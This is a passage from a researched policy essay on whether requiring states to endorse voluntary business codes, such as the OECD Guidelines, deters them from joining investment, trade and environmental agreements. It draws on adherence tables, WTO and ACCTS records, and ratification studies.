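The Guidelines do not seem to have caused the collapse. In his April 1998 report to ministers (OECD, *Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, 1998), the chairman of the negotiating group listed annexing the Guidelines among the main elements of the agreement, most of which already had a text. He did not mention the Guidelines among the main political issues still to resolve.

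Members disagreed about exceptions for culture, national security, subsidies and regional groups such as the European Union, and about how to treat intellectual property. A few were concerned about letting investors take governments to arbitration, especially over decisions made before an investment was in place. Members had also not agreed on how to handle cases in which one country's laws penalised companies for investing in another. The Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* reports that American negotiators were dissatisfied with the draft and opposed setting new deadlines. Meanwhile, the treaty had become a focus of public argument about globalisation.

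After two missed deadlines, ministers called for a period of national assessment and asked for the talks to continue in October 1998 (USINFO, *OECD Ministerial Statement on Global Investment Talks*, 1998). France withdrew that month, and the negotiations never resumed.

The members' own disagreements ended the talks before either prediction could be tested, and even a finished MAI might not have shown which was right. Bridge expected labour and environmental standards to appear in at least the preamble, the Guidelines, and a separate article on lowering standards to attract investment. Some members wanted that article to be legally binding and open to arbitration, and they seemed to be prevailing in 1997. If they had succeeded, a government that stayed out because it disliked labour standards in an investment treaty would have had both a binding article and a voluntary code to object to.

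The accession talks might have been more revealing than the final list of parties. Under the draft, a preparatory group would negotiate with interested states before the treaty entered into force. If any of these states had asked for a milder endorsement or for relief from the contact office, the members would have had to decide how much the code mattered to them.

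## Have codes for companies kept states out of investment agreements since?

After the MAI failed, the Guidelines remained part of the OECD's investment Declaration, which countries outside the organisation could still adhere to. The Declaration is an imperfect substitute for a binding treaty, but any government that adheres to it must endorse the Guidelines. By September 2024, at least 22 states had adhered from outside the OECD.

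### Who adhered, and when

The OECD's list of 13 non-member adherents leaves out states that have since become members. It also leaves out Mauritius, which adhered in September 2024 according to the OECD's *Participation Plan* for its investment committee. The OECD's collection of basic texts on the Declaration gives adherence dates for four of these later members: Colombia, Costa Rica, Latvia and Lithuania. ANBA, a news agency that covers trade between Brazil and the Arab world, named four more (Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia) when it reported Morocco's adherence in November 2009. OECD documents differ by a few days on some dates, so the table gives only months.

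| State | Adhered | OECD membership as of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | April 1997 | Candidate |
| Brazil | November 1997 | Candidate |
| Chile | By November 1998 | Member since 2010 |
| Lithuania | September 2001 | Member since 2018 |
| Latvia | January 2004 | Member since 2016 |
| Romania | April 2005 | Candidate |
| Egypt | July 2007 | Neither |
| Peru | July 2008 | Candidate |
| Estonia | By November 2009 | Member since 2010 |
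| Israel | By November 2009 | Member since 2010 |
| Slovenia | By November 2009 | Member since 2010 |
| Morocco | November 2009 | Neither |
| Colombia | December 2011 | Member since 2020 |
| Tunisia | May 2012 | Neither |
| Costa Rica | September 2013 | Member since 2021 |
| Jordan | November 2013 | Neither |
| Ukraine | March 2017 | Neither |
| Kazakhstan | June 2017 | Neither |
| Croatia | October 2019 | Candidate |
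| Uruguay | February 2021 | Neither |
| Bulgaria | June 2022 | Candidate |
| Mauritius | September 2024 | Neither |

The sceptics in the MAI talks had predicted that many non-members would refuse to endorse the code, and most have never endorsed it. By September 2024, 14 of the roughly 155 United Nations members outside the OECD had adhered. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Egypt and South Africa all sent officials to the OECD's 1997 session on the MAI, and only Egypt has adhered. But other parts of the package may have kept the rest out.

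### Did tougher Guidelines slow adherence?

The Guidelines became more demanding while non-members were joining, which makes it possible to compare how quickly states joined before and after each revision. In June 2000, a new OECD decision required contact points to meet and report every year, and the accompanying guidance set out how to handle complaints about particular companies. The 2011 revision obliged governments to give their contact points staff and money, within their own budget priorities. It also widened the range of possible complaints by adding a chapter on human rights and asking companies to check their operations and business partners for likely harm.

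In 2023 the adhering governments strengthened the procedures meant to make contact points visible, effective and comparable across countries. They also rewrote the Declaration, which now commits them, though not legally, to promoting responsible business through their trade and investment policies. They should also put sustainable development first when they offer incentives to investors, and keep restrictions based on national security proportionate. A state adhering today therefore endorses more recommendations about its own policies than Argentina did in 1997.

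| Period | States that adhered | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 1997 to June 2000 | 3 to 6 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| June 2000 to May 2011 | 6 to 9 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| May 2011 to June 2023 | 9 | 0.7 |
| June 2023 to September 2024 | 1 | 0.8 |

The table gives ranges because Estonia, Israel and Slovenia could have adhered before or after the 2000 revision. The table cannot show whether that revision slowed adherence, because of this uncertainty and because the first period lasted only three years. The last period is also too short to be informative.

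Comparing the periods before and after 2011 is better, since each is longer than a decade, and the pace at which states joined hardly changed. A large deterrent effect therefore looks unlikely, but a modest one could go unnoticed. About eight states join each decade, so a revision that deterred a quarter of the likely joiners would mean only two fewer a decade.

Colombia adhered less than seven months after the 2011 revision. It had probably begun the process under the old text. If so, the stricter terms did not stop it from joining.

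The OECD's efforts to recruit states may have hidden some deterrence. When its ministers welcomed the revised Guidelines in 2000, they also promised to encourage non-members to adhere. More active recruitment could have made up for any states that the heavier duties kept away.

None of the eight non-members that had adhered by May 2011 left after that year's revision or the next one. But leaving is more conspicuous than never joining, so a government might put up with a revision that would have kept it out. Adhering also gave non-members a say in the 2023 update, in which all 51 adherent governments took part.

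### Equal treatment and the prospect of membership

When Morocco adhered, the OECD's announcement put the promise to treat foreign investors like local ones before the promise to encourage responsible business. ANBA's report added that Moroccan investors could expect equal treatment in the other adhering countries. That benefit matters most to countries whose companies invest abroad, and a government might accept the Guidelines to get it.

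Equal treatment also burdens adherents, because a binding OECD decision requires them to report every measure that departs from it. A government that favours domestic companies must therefore disclose this. The Declaration leaves governments free to regulate the entry of foreign investment, but a state with many rules that discriminate against established foreign companies could find this disclosure more troublesome than a contact office. Adherents also pay for their seat on the committee, and the fee is twice what ordinary participants pay in one of its subsidiary bodies. None of these burdens comes from the content of the Guidelines, but any of them could keep a state out.

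OECD membership is the strongest documented incentive to accept the Declaration. Candidates are expected to accept it, and 14 of the 22 states had become members or candidates by September 2024. Bulgaria exchanged letters of adherence on 1 June 2022, nine days before the OECD adopted the plan for its accession. Its decision is weak evidence of what it thought of the code, because refusing the code would have put its accession at risk.

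OECD membership was a more distant prospect for other states. Chile joined in May 2010, more than eleven years after adhering, and Colombia joined more than eight years after adhering, according to the OECD's list of ratifications. Brazil was still a candidate almost 27 years after it adhered. These governments may have hoped for membership from the start, but it was too uncertain to explain their decisions to adhere as easily as it explains Bulgaria's.

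Eight of the 22 were neither members nor candidates in September 2024. None adhered before the 2000 revision, two adhered between 2000 and 2011, five between 2011 and 2023, and Mauritius in 2024. If stricter Guidelines had deterred states with no immediate prospect of membership, fewer of them should have adhered after 2011, but more did. These counts probably exaggerate the increase, since recent adherents have had less time to become candidates. Four of the eight are Arab states that adhered between 2007 and 2013, so they may have followed their neighbours' example.

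The record is evidence against the prediction that endorsing the Guidelines would deter states already seeking foreign investment or closer ties with the OECD. It is much weaker evidence that the Guidelines would attract states, because every state in the table could have joined for equal treatment or the prospect of membership.

### Why China and India are absent

China, India and South Africa have taken part in the OECD's work on the Declaration only as occasional guests. In July 2013 the OECD approved them as "invitees", a status that lets a committee invite them to individual meetings. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Viet Nam have the same status.

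The response to a separate invitation suggests that China, India and South Africa keep their distance from the OECD for reasons beyond the Guidelines, its code for companies. In July 2009 the OECD invited all three to become associates in its Freedom of Investment Roundtable, a forum for discussing investment policy. Associates pay no fee and need not adhere to the Declaration, and Indonesia and Russia accepted that year without adhering. Fifteen years later, China, India and South Africa had still not accepted. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted either, even though both had endorsed the Guidelines in 1997.

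The promise of equal treatment may deter China and India more than the Guidelines do, since both have long restricted foreign companies in some industries. This explanation is less convincing for Singapore, which is very open to foreign investment. Singapore may see little to gain from joining, because investors already regard it as reliable and a non-binding promise would hardly improve its reputation.

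Indonesia and Thailand became candidates for OECD membership in 2024 without having adhered to the Guidelines. If they adhere while seeking membership, their decisions will be as hard to interpret as Bulgaria's.

### A milder clause at the WTO

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement is a second test, with a much weaker reference to business conduct. It is "plurilateral", so it would bind only the WTO members that choose to join. Governments would publish their investment rules, simplify permits and co-operate with one another. Jose explains in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* that it does not open markets, protect investments or let investors take governments to arbitration.

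According to the WTO's early 2024 factsheet *Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement*, the agreement has a section on sustainable investment that encourages investors and companies to adopt principles and standards of responsible business. This requires much less of a state than the Guidelines do. The agreement provides for contact offices, but to assist investors rather than to hear complaints about them. The clause is only slightly stronger than a favourable mention in a preamble, so few governments would have reason to fear it.

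Participation in the initiative has grown steadily, from 70 WTO members in December 2017 to 98 in November 2019 and more than 120 by early 2024. By October 2026 it had 131, or 79% of the WTO's membership, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026). Of these, 94 are developing countries (Sauvant and Aggarwal, *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, 2026). The negotiators finished the text in November 2023, so countries that joined later, such as Bangladesh in March 2026, were in much the same position as states acceding to a treaty.

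These countries had other reasons to join. Jose identifies special treatment as a key motive for many developing countries, because they can delay difficult obligations until they have received help to meet them. The WTO's *Members participating in Investment Facilitation for Development (IFD) Agreement* reports that in March 2026 the European Union said the European Investment Bank would provide up to €300 million for projects in selected participating countries. Some governments might therefore have joined even if they disliked the clause. The 131 have also backed an agreement that is not yet in force, which is a weaker commitment than ratifying it.

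In late 2026 the agreement had still not been added to the WTO's rulebook. Adding it requires consensus, and Trade β Blog counts twelve failed attempts. India, South Africa and Türkiye blocked it at first, but South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025 and Türkiye did the same at the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026. There, 165 of the 166 members supported adding the agreement, and only India refused. The participants said they would keep working to bring it into force.

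### What the objectors cite

Jose describes two main objections to adding the agreement, and neither concerns responsible business. The first is that WTO members never authorised negotiations on investment. According to a briefing from the think tank IISD (2026), they had decided in 2004 to drop the subject. The second is that agreements among only some members would weaken the WTO and distract from older disputes, such as the one over agriculture.

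India's government has made both arguments. Its commerce ministry said in March 2026 that India had refused because of a "systemic issue", according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). In September India proposed principles for accepting such agreements. These would protect the rights of members that stay out, keep special treatment for developing countries and prevent new agreements from draining the WTO's budget. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether the proposal is a real change of position.

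An Indian policy paper, *Investment Facilitation for Development at WTO*, comes closer to the worry that a voluntary code might become binding. It argues that the agreement's procedural rules turn domestic regulatory practice into new binding commitments. But it objects to rules on how governments handle investors, which are already binding, and not to voluntary recommendations for companies.

These arguments explain a veto better than a decision not to join. In March 2026, 36 members supported adding the agreement to the rulebook but had not joined it. The Lowy Institute had earlier counted all 38 members then outside the agreement as opponents, which confuses not joining with opposing it. The institute also reported a concern about losing flexibility to regulate foreign investment, and Jose mentions the cost of carrying out reforms across several ministries and levels of government. Either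 could keep a state out even if it did not object to the business conduct clause.

The Chinese commerce ministry's *Members Participating in the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement* lists China as a participant. A mild request to companies is therefore unlikely to be keeping China out of the OECD Declaration. China may still object to the complaints procedure, equal treatment, or a code written by an organisation it does not belong to.

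### Clauses in treaties between two countries

India has not adhered to the Declaration and has blocked the WTO agreement, yet it accepts voluntary standards for companies in its own treaties. In its 2016 model investment treaty, India asks investors to try to adopt recognised standards of corporate social responsibility voluntarily. The investment treaty it signed with Brazil in January 2020 has an article on the same subject. India's resistance elsewhere is therefore more likely to be about who writes the rules, and where, than about voluntary standards for companies.

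Such a clause is unlikely to keep a state out of a treaty between two countries, because either government can usually get the clause softened or removed before signing.

The period between signature and ratification is more promising to study, because the wording is fixed by then. A researcher could compare how often and how quickly similar pairs of countries ratify treaties with and without the clause. The comparison would have to account for arbitration provisions, which can provoke much stronger opposition than a voluntary standard. It would also miss any government that refused to sign because of the clause.

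## What do trade agreements show?

World trade rules offer a rough before-and-after test of making a text compulsory. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade before the WTO, members could choose whether to accept a set of extra agreements concluded in 1979. In 1995 the WTO made the successors of most of them compulsory. Negotiators called these agreements "codes", but they legally bound every government that accepted them, so the comparison concerns treaty design in general rather than voluntary codes specifically. Governments usually have more to fear from a binding text than from a voluntary one, so if making these codes compulsory deterred few states, requiring endorsement of a voluntary code should normally deter even fewer.

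### Seven codes that members could refuse

The codes came out of the Tokyo Round, a set of trade negotiations in the 1970s, and mostly dealt with barriers other than tariffs. The anti-dumping code limited when governments could put extra duties on goods sold abroad more cheaply than at home. The code on technical barriers was meant to stop product standards from shutting out foreign goods. Rich countries took the lead, and Grey noted in *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"* that "the main industrialised countries" were applying the codes.

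The table below counts the governments that had accepted each code by June 1995, as listed in the WTO's *Appendix* to its index of GATT law. The count includes the United States for every code, although the country had by then withdrawn from five, presumably because the WTO's versions had replaced them. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, could accept a code for all its members at once, so the third column counts its twelve members individually.

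| Code | Acceptances | GATT members covered | Share of all 128 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical barriers | 43 | 42 | 33% |
| Customs valuation | 32 | 42 | 33% |
| Import licensing | 28 | 38 | 30% |
| Anti-dumping | 25 | 36 | 28% |
| Subsidies | 24 | 35 | 27% |
| Government procurement | 14 | 23 | 18% |
| Civil aircraft | 21 | 21 | 16% |

Only a third of the members had accepted even the most popular codes. About 70 members, nearly all of them developing countries, had accepted none of the seven.

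Many of these governments may have been indifferent to the codes rather than opposed to them. A member that refused a code kept its existing GATT rights and sometimes gained from the code anyway. For example, a customs service that adopted clearer rules for valuing imports was unlikely to run a separate system for goods from countries that had not signed.

Signatories did reserve some benefits for one another. Only they could bring disputes under a code, as the WTO's *Participants* explains. The United States also used the subsidies code as a bargaining tool. It had to find that subsidised imports from a signatory were harming American producers before it put a duty on them, but it generally did not extend this protection to other countries. India accepted the code in 1980, but the United States gave it the protection only after India complained to GATT. Most developing countries still stayed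 out of the subsidies code, so these benefits were not enough to attract them.

### When the codes became compulsory

The WTO opened in January 1995 with a rule, called the single undertaking, that members must accept nearly all its agreements together. According to the WTO's *Plurilaterals*, only four Tokyo Round agreements stayed optional: those on civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef.

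Every GATT member except Yugoslavia, which had broken up, joined the WTO within about two years. Bangladesh, Ghana and Kenya, which had accepted none of the codes, were members from the first day. They took on the new versions of the codes and binding agreements on services and intellectual property that had no equivalent in GATT.

As with optional protocols, the number of states that refuse an optional code is only an upper limit on how many a compulsory version would keep out. That limit was 86 for the two most widely accepted codes, but none of the 86 appears to have stayed out because the codes' successors were compulsory. The number of refusals can therefore greatly overstate how many states a compulsory code would deter.

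But GATT members had no attractive alternative to joining the WTO. The old GATT ended a year after the WTO began, so a government that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to the largest markets. Governments might have disliked the codes and still preferred them to exclusion. The WTO also gave developing countries more time to comply. For example, those that had not accepted the 1979 code on customs valuation could postpone applying the new version for five years.

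Applicants from outside GATT are a better test, because they had no membership to lose. In January 1995, 20 governments were negotiating to enter or re-enter GATT, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. They then had to apply to the WTO instead and accept its compulsory agreements. Eighteen joined, starting with Ecuador and Bulgaria in 1996 and ending with Russia in 2012. Algeria and Belarus were still outside in March 2026, when the WTO had 166 members.

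Accession slowed under the WTO, which at first seems to suggest the opposite. GATT grew from 84 members at the end of 1979 to 128 at the start of 1995, almost three a year. The WTO added 38 in 31 years, little more than one a year.

Most of the difference in pace between GATT and WTO accessions comes from how states joined. According to WTO figures, 29 of GATT's 44 newcomers used a simplified procedure for former colonies and for territories that had gained control of their own trade policy. The other 15 negotiated full terms of entry, at an average of one a year. The WTO has no simplified procedure, and its newcomers have joined at an average of 1.2 a year.

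| Period | Codes | Newcomers that negotiated full terms | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to 1994 | Optional | 15 | 1.0 |
| 1995 to March 2026 | Mostly compulsory | 38 | 1.2 |

This comparison shows no sign of a large deterrent effect. It could hide a smaller one, because the break-up of the Soviet Union created new applicants shortly before the rules changed, and the average might have risen further without the compulsory codes.

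Fourteen governments joined GATT in 1994 alone, eleven of them by the simplified procedure. Negotiators had finished the WTO's rules by then, and a GATT member could become a founding member of the WTO without its longer accession process. The governments' hurry to join suggests that they did not dread the compulsory codes.

Access to foreign markets probably explains most of this. A country whose exports faced discrimination everywhere could accept many unwelcome rules and still gain from membership. The evidence therefore applies best to agreements with similarly valuable benefits. States could decline to join an agreement that offers little, even if its rules were much less burdensome.

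### A promise to join later

The agreement on government procurement, which opens public contracts to foreign bidders, gives some evidence on milder conditions. It stayed optional after 1995, and most WTO members have never joined it. But existing members persuaded several WTO applicants to promise, in their terms of entry, that they would later seek to join the agreement.

At least five new WTO members kept their promise to open their public contracts. China made the same promise in 2001 and was still negotiating more than twenty years later. The promise did not keep China out of the WTO, perhaps partly because it set no firm date for opening the contracts.

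Requiring states to endorse a voluntary code could work in much the same way. Governments might endorse the code readily because doing so changes little when they join. The requirement would then deter few states, but endorsement would also be weak evidence of what they intended to do later.

### A voluntary code inside the WTO

The WTO also has an attached code that is more like the OECD Guidelines. Annex 3 of its agreement on technical barriers to trade is the Code of Good Practice, written for organisations that draw up product standards. These standards are voluntary specifications for manufacturers, such as a recommended size for a screw thread. An organisation that accepts the code agrees not to favour domestic products, to use international standards where suitable, and to publish its work programme.

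WTO members must ensure that their central government standards bodies accept and comply with the code, as *The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT)* explains. They need only take reasonable measures to get local government, private and regional bodies to do the same. A private standards institute can therefore refuse the code, or accept it and later withdraw, and its government has broken no rule if it made a reasonable effort to persuade the institute.

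The WTO code divides duties in a similar way to the OECD Guidelines, but it goes further because it uses governments to bind one of the groups it addresses. The code is in practice compulsory where the state itself writes the standards.

All 38 governments that have joined since 1995 accepted these terms, so the code did not keep them out. It was probably too minor to affect the decision for most of them. An applicant had to negotiate tariffs on thousands of products, whereas it could usually make a government standards office comply with the code by administrative order. Exporting countries also had a reason to support the code because it discourages other countries from writing standards that favour their own industries.

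Its success is accordingly weak evidence about codes on more sensitive subjects, such as the labour standards in the OECD Guidelines.

### Guidelines for green labels

The Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS), signed in 2024 by Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland, is a closer match for a voluntary code that states must take on when they join. SECO's *ACCTS*, a summary by the Swiss economic affairs ministry, lists tariff-free access for 360 environmental products, the opening of 114 services, and a ban on particularly harmful subsidies for coal, oil and gas. Besides these binding rules, the agreement includes 13 guidelines for voluntary eco-labels, which tell buyers about a product's effect on the environment.

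New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) is the treaty's depositary, so it receives ratifications and requests to join. MFAT's *Chapter 5 Ecolabelling* recommends, among other things, that labels be truthful and verifiable, rest on sound science and treat products alike wherever they come from. The guidelines are "not legally binding", according to a footnote, but the parties "shall promote" them.

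Each party must also name a National Contact Point within 90 days of the agreement taking effect for it. The contact point publicises the guidelines, answers questions about them and can bring interested groups together with the organisations that run labels. The text gives it no power to rule that a label falls short of the guidelines. The treaty's arbitration procedure does not cover the chapter, although one party may ask another for consultations, and the other must give the request "sympathetic consideration". On the five-point scale this is strength 3, a code with a procedural duty, and the duty is about as light as the one in the OECD Guidelines before 2000.

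The code is more closely tied to the agreement for states that join later. *Joint Ministerial Declaration on the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability* (MFAT, 2025) lists readiness to comply fully with the agreement's standards among the conditions for joining. A state that wanted the tariff cuts but not the label guidelines would apparently have to accept both, which would make promoting the code a condition of accession (strength 4).

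Applicants must also have a record of keeping their trade, climate and sustainability commitments, and every existing party must agree to admit them. The founders can judge an applicant's willingness to comply from its past conduct, so they have little need to infer it from a promise to promote labelling guidelines. The guidelines therefore add almost nothing to the screening.

### How the guidelines came to be so mild

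New Zealand's negotiating papers help explain the light duties. In briefings released as MFAT's *OIA 30011* (2025), officials wanted the arrangements for the guidelines to be effective but use as few resources as possible. They also hoped for a procedure to deal with alleged breaches, but the final text provides only for consultations between governments.

Environmental Choice, a labelling scheme owned by the New Zealand government, pressed for stricter guidelines that would treat the standards of the Global Ecolabelling Network, an association of independently checked labels, as a minimum. Officials had already told the scheme that they were writing best-practice guidelines and did not mean to endorse particular labels, and the final text sets no such minimum. A minimum would have been harder to accept for countries whose labels fell below it, so the negotiators may have avoided the version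 most likely to deter later applicants.

The voluntary labelling code caused little trouble in the ACCTS negotiations and probably did not delay the agreement. In February 2023, New Zealand officials described the labelling chapter as one of the most advanced, with only questions of scope unresolved. According to MFAT's *Timeline and history of ACCTS*, the participants had settled the guidelines by June 2023, 13 months before they announced a deal on the whole agreement.

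Fiji and Norway helped launch the talks in 2019, but neither signed the agreement. Norway is a large exporter of oil and gas, so the binding rules on fossil fuel subsidies seem more likely to have deterred it than the guidelines on labels. This is an inference from Norway's economy, because the ministry's history of the talks does not include either government's reasons.

### Who has joined so far

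No outside state had been able to join by September 2026, because other WTO members can accede only once the agreement is in force. New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) still listed it as not in force that month. MFAT states that entry into force requires three of the four signatories to complete their domestic procedures. New Zealand ratified in July 2025, and Iceland had done so by March 2026. In March 2026, a majority of Costa Rica's legislative committee on foreign trade also backed approval (Asamblea Legislativa, *Dictamen afirmativo de mayoría, Expediente 25060*, 2026), and the four trade ministers repeated their invitation to all WTO members (MFAT, *Joint Ministerial Statement*, 2026).

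States can already apply in writing, and the ministry's timeline mentions no application. The encyclopedia article *Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability* cites a report that the United Kingdom refused to join. This was apparently in 2021, two years before the labelling guidelines were complete, so the final guidelines cannot have been the reason. *Is there a case for the EU to join the Agreement*, by the French think tank IDDRI, argues that the European Union has more reasons to join than to stay out. Because it addresses what the EU should want, it doesn't show what EU governments think about the guidelines.

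Outsiders may also have little to gain from joining. WTO rules generally allow countries to give one another special tariffs only in agreements that cover substantially all their trade. ACCTS is much narrower, and SECO describes it as developed in line with WTO rules. Its tariff cuts should therefore be open to every WTO member, and a Korean maker of solar panels can benefit from them whether or not Korea joins. With so little to gain, even a tiny burden could be enough to keep a government out. But the same government might stay out without any burden because it sees no reason to spend time on accession.

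Slow growth is also normal for agreements of this kind. Singapore, New Zealand and Chile signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, an open agreement on digital trade, in June 2020. It took effect in January 2021 and gained its first new member, South Korea, in May 2024. Costa Rica became the fifth member in September 2026, nearly four years after it applied, according to The Straits Times' *Costa Rica joins digital trade agreement*. Even if ACCTS enters into force in 2027 and no new members have joined by 2029, that would be no reason to think the labelling guidelines had deterred them.

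Applications to join would be more informative than the list of parties. A request to be excused from promoting the guidelines or naming a contact point would be direct evidence of a burden. If applicants negotiated only about subsidies and services, the guidelines would look unimportant.

### A binding code that states could trim

The United Nations code for liner shipping shows how governments may respond when a code is legally binding and they dislike part of it. A UN conference adopted it in 1974 as the Convention on a Code of Conduct for Liner Conferences. Liner conferences were groups of shipping companies that ran scheduled services on the same route and agreed their prices. Developing countries wanted the code to help them build merchant fleets. It entitled the shipping companies of the two countries at either end of a route to equal shares of the conference's cargo. The best-known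 version of the formula gave each side 40% and left 20% for companies from elsewhere.

Despite its title, the convention bound the states that joined it. European Community governments disagreed over whether to accept it, because the cargo shares conflicted with open competition between their own shipping companies. In 1979 the Community adopted a regulation that let its members join if they made reservations. Under these, the sharing rules did not apply to trade between Community members or, where the other side reciprocated, to trade with other OECD countries. West Germany and the Netherlands acceded in 1983, and their fleets gave the convention the tonnage it needed to enter into force.

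Both countries would appear on a list of parties as having accepted the code, although they had excluded one of its central rules from much of their trade. If the convention had not allowed reservations, they might have stayed out, and it would have taken effect later.

The case is indirectly relevant to voluntary codes. A government that objects to a binding duty attached to a code, such as running a contact office, could likewise join with a reservation or a special term of accession. If negotiators forbid both, they are more likely to lose members over the code.

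### Escape clauses, labour and the environment

Statistical work on trade agreements has focused more on escape clauses than on voluntary codes. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested whether states join a demanding agreement more readily if it lets them lawfully suspend their promises. They studied anti-dumping duties, which let a WTO member raise its tariffs on particular goods without breaking its commitments. Only governments with the necessary domestic laws and officials can use this option, so it is worth more to some states than to others.

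A simple comparison of states with and without anti-dumping systems would have been misleading, since a government may set one up because it expects to join the WTO. Kucik and Reinhardt therefore used a statistical model that allowed for influence in both directions. They found that states with an anti-dumping system were significantly more likely to join the WTO. These states also accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

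The finding fits the record of the Tokyo Round codes, where governments also accepted demanding rules when the terms gave them some flexibility. But it depends on how well the model separates the two directions of influence, which is hard to check. It also concerns a way out of binding duties rather than a voluntary code. Governments that value a way out should find a text that never binds them even easier to accept, unless they fear it will later become binding.

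Researchers have mostly studied why governments include labour and environmental clauses in trade agreements and what the clauses achieve. They have much less often studied whether the clauses change which countries sign. The number of agreements with such clauses has grown quickly. More than half of the trade agreements signed between 2016 and 2021 contained climate provisions, up from 18% of those concluded between 1990 and 2015, according to a United Nations report covered in Down To Earth's *Only 7% of climate provisions in recent trade deals tackle technology barriers* (2026).

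Climate clauses have therefore not stopped governments from concluding trade agreements, although these figures leave out any talks that failed or never began because of such a clause.

The wording of the clauses suggests that negotiators also adapt them to what their partners will accept. Eight regional trade agreements signed between 2023 and 2025 contain 179 climate provisions, according to the same report. Most call only for governments to make an effort, 22% are general statements of intent and 18% call for co-operation. A country that would have rejected a firm duty to cut emissions could accept many of these without changing any policy. Their spread is better evidence that governments readily accept mild clauses than that they would accept stricter ones.

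A researcher could learn more from agreements that some of the negotiating countries declined to sign. The negotiating records would show whether the clause was still in dispute when those countries left. The New Zealand papers on ACCTS are close to this kind of record, because they describe the state of the labelling chapter while Fiji and Norway were still taking part.

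## What do environmental agreements show?

Governments have concluded hundreds of environmental treaties since 1950, many of them open to every country, so researchers can test statistically whether demanding terms keep states out. None of their studies recorded whether a treaty came with a voluntary code, so the findings concern the design of binding treaties in general. Agreements on hazardous chemicals and on fishing allow a closer look at voluntary codes, but these codes were free-standing, and governments could follow them without joining any treaty.

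### Counting ratifications

Bernauer and colleagues tested the supposed trade-off between depth and membership on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many states had ratified each one by 2006, and the totals ranged from 1 to 180.

They then read each treaty and recorded whether it had specific obligations, monitoring, enforcement, a procedure for settling disputes, a secretariat, and technical or financial assistance. Specific obligations meant quantitative targets, which the Kyoto Protocol set but its parent agreement, the 1992 UN climate convention, did not. The researchers had tried finer scales, but many categories were nearly empty and the coding became less reliable. A treaty whose compliance committee cannot impose penalties therefore counts as having enforcement, just like one whose committee can.

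Their statistical model, a negative binomial regression, suits counts that vary widely. In simplified form, it is

*expected ratifications = years open × exp(a + b₁ × targets + b₂ × monitoring + …)*

where each feature equals 1 if the treaty has it and 0 if not. Including the years open allows for the longer time that older treaties have had to attract members. Each feature multiplies the expected number of ratifications by a fixed factor. For quantitative targets, *b₁* is −0.356, which gives a factor of 0.70. A treaty that would otherwise have 50 ratifications would thus be expected to have 35.

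The table shows the estimated effect of each feature, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Feature | Change in expected ratifications | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative targets | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
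| Assistance for developing countries only | +648% | +360% to +1,110% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |
| An existing secretariat | −16% | −40% to +19% |

Quantitative targets reduced membership, as the trade-off predicts, but monitoring and enforcement had no detectable effect. The intervals for those two effects include a loss of a fifth of the members, so the study does not establish that monitoring and enforcement are harmless. Bernauer and colleagues also could not rule out that most of these provisions were too weak for any government to fear. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a procedure with real consequences.

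Dispute settlement procedures seem to encourage states to join a treaty, perhaps by reassuring them that others will keep their promises. Of the three kinds of procedure studied, only referral to an outside body, such as the International Court of Justice, had a clear positive effect on membership. Elaborate procedures inside the treaty had no significant effect.

The figure for assistance to developing countries is too large to take literally. Only 25 treaties in the sample offered such assistance, including the conventions on climate change and desertification, which governments designed for nearly universal membership. Many states would probably have joined these treaties for less money. But the effect of assistance was stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the assistance also led them to join.

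The negative result for secretariats surprised the researchers, who had expected small states to value a secretariat's help. They suggested that treaties with their own secretariat may simply be more ambitious. Results for other features could have a similar explanation, since a treaty's features partly reflect the problem it deals with. The model controls for a treaty's subject and whether it protects a global public good, but only in broad categories. Its predictions for individual treaties can be far off. It predicted 56 ratifications for the main convention on pollution from ships, which had 26 in the study's data, and 28 for the one on migratory species, which had 59.

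### Did negotiators choose terms that states would accept?

The study covers only treaties that negotiators finished, and negotiators may already have softened the terms that would have kept states out. Bernauer and colleagues replied that if negotiators had adapted every treaty to what states would accept, all the treaties would have similar numbers of members, and they do not. This rules out perfect adaptation, but partial adaptation is enough to bias the estimates. Negotiators might drop strict targets whenever a large group of states objects, and membership could still vary widely because some problems concern more countries than others.

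The researchers also repeated the analysis for countries grouped by population, income and type of government. The main results held in each group, which counts against the idea that powerful states had shaped the treaties to suit themselves. Negotiators may still have avoided terms unpopular with everyone.

Bernauer and colleagues conceded they could not fully solve this problem. They thought they had probably underestimated how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter states from joining. They probably overestimated how much assistance encourages states to join, because negotiators are most likely to offer it when a treaty needs many developing countries as members.

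### Why an earlier version found a smaller effect

In a working paper with the same title, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2010) estimated that quantitative targets reduced ratifications by 13%, with an interval from a 37% reduction to a 23% increase. They concluded that the effect was minor and statistically insignificant. The 2013 paper estimated a 30% reduction, which was statistically significant.

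Bernauer and colleagues' earlier and published versions used nearly the same sample (212 and 211 treaties) but different models. The earlier version's main analysis also included majority voting, unanimous voting and regular meetings, and split dispute settlement into three types. The published version used a single variable for dispute settlement and moved the three types, unanimous voting and regular meetings to supplementary checks.

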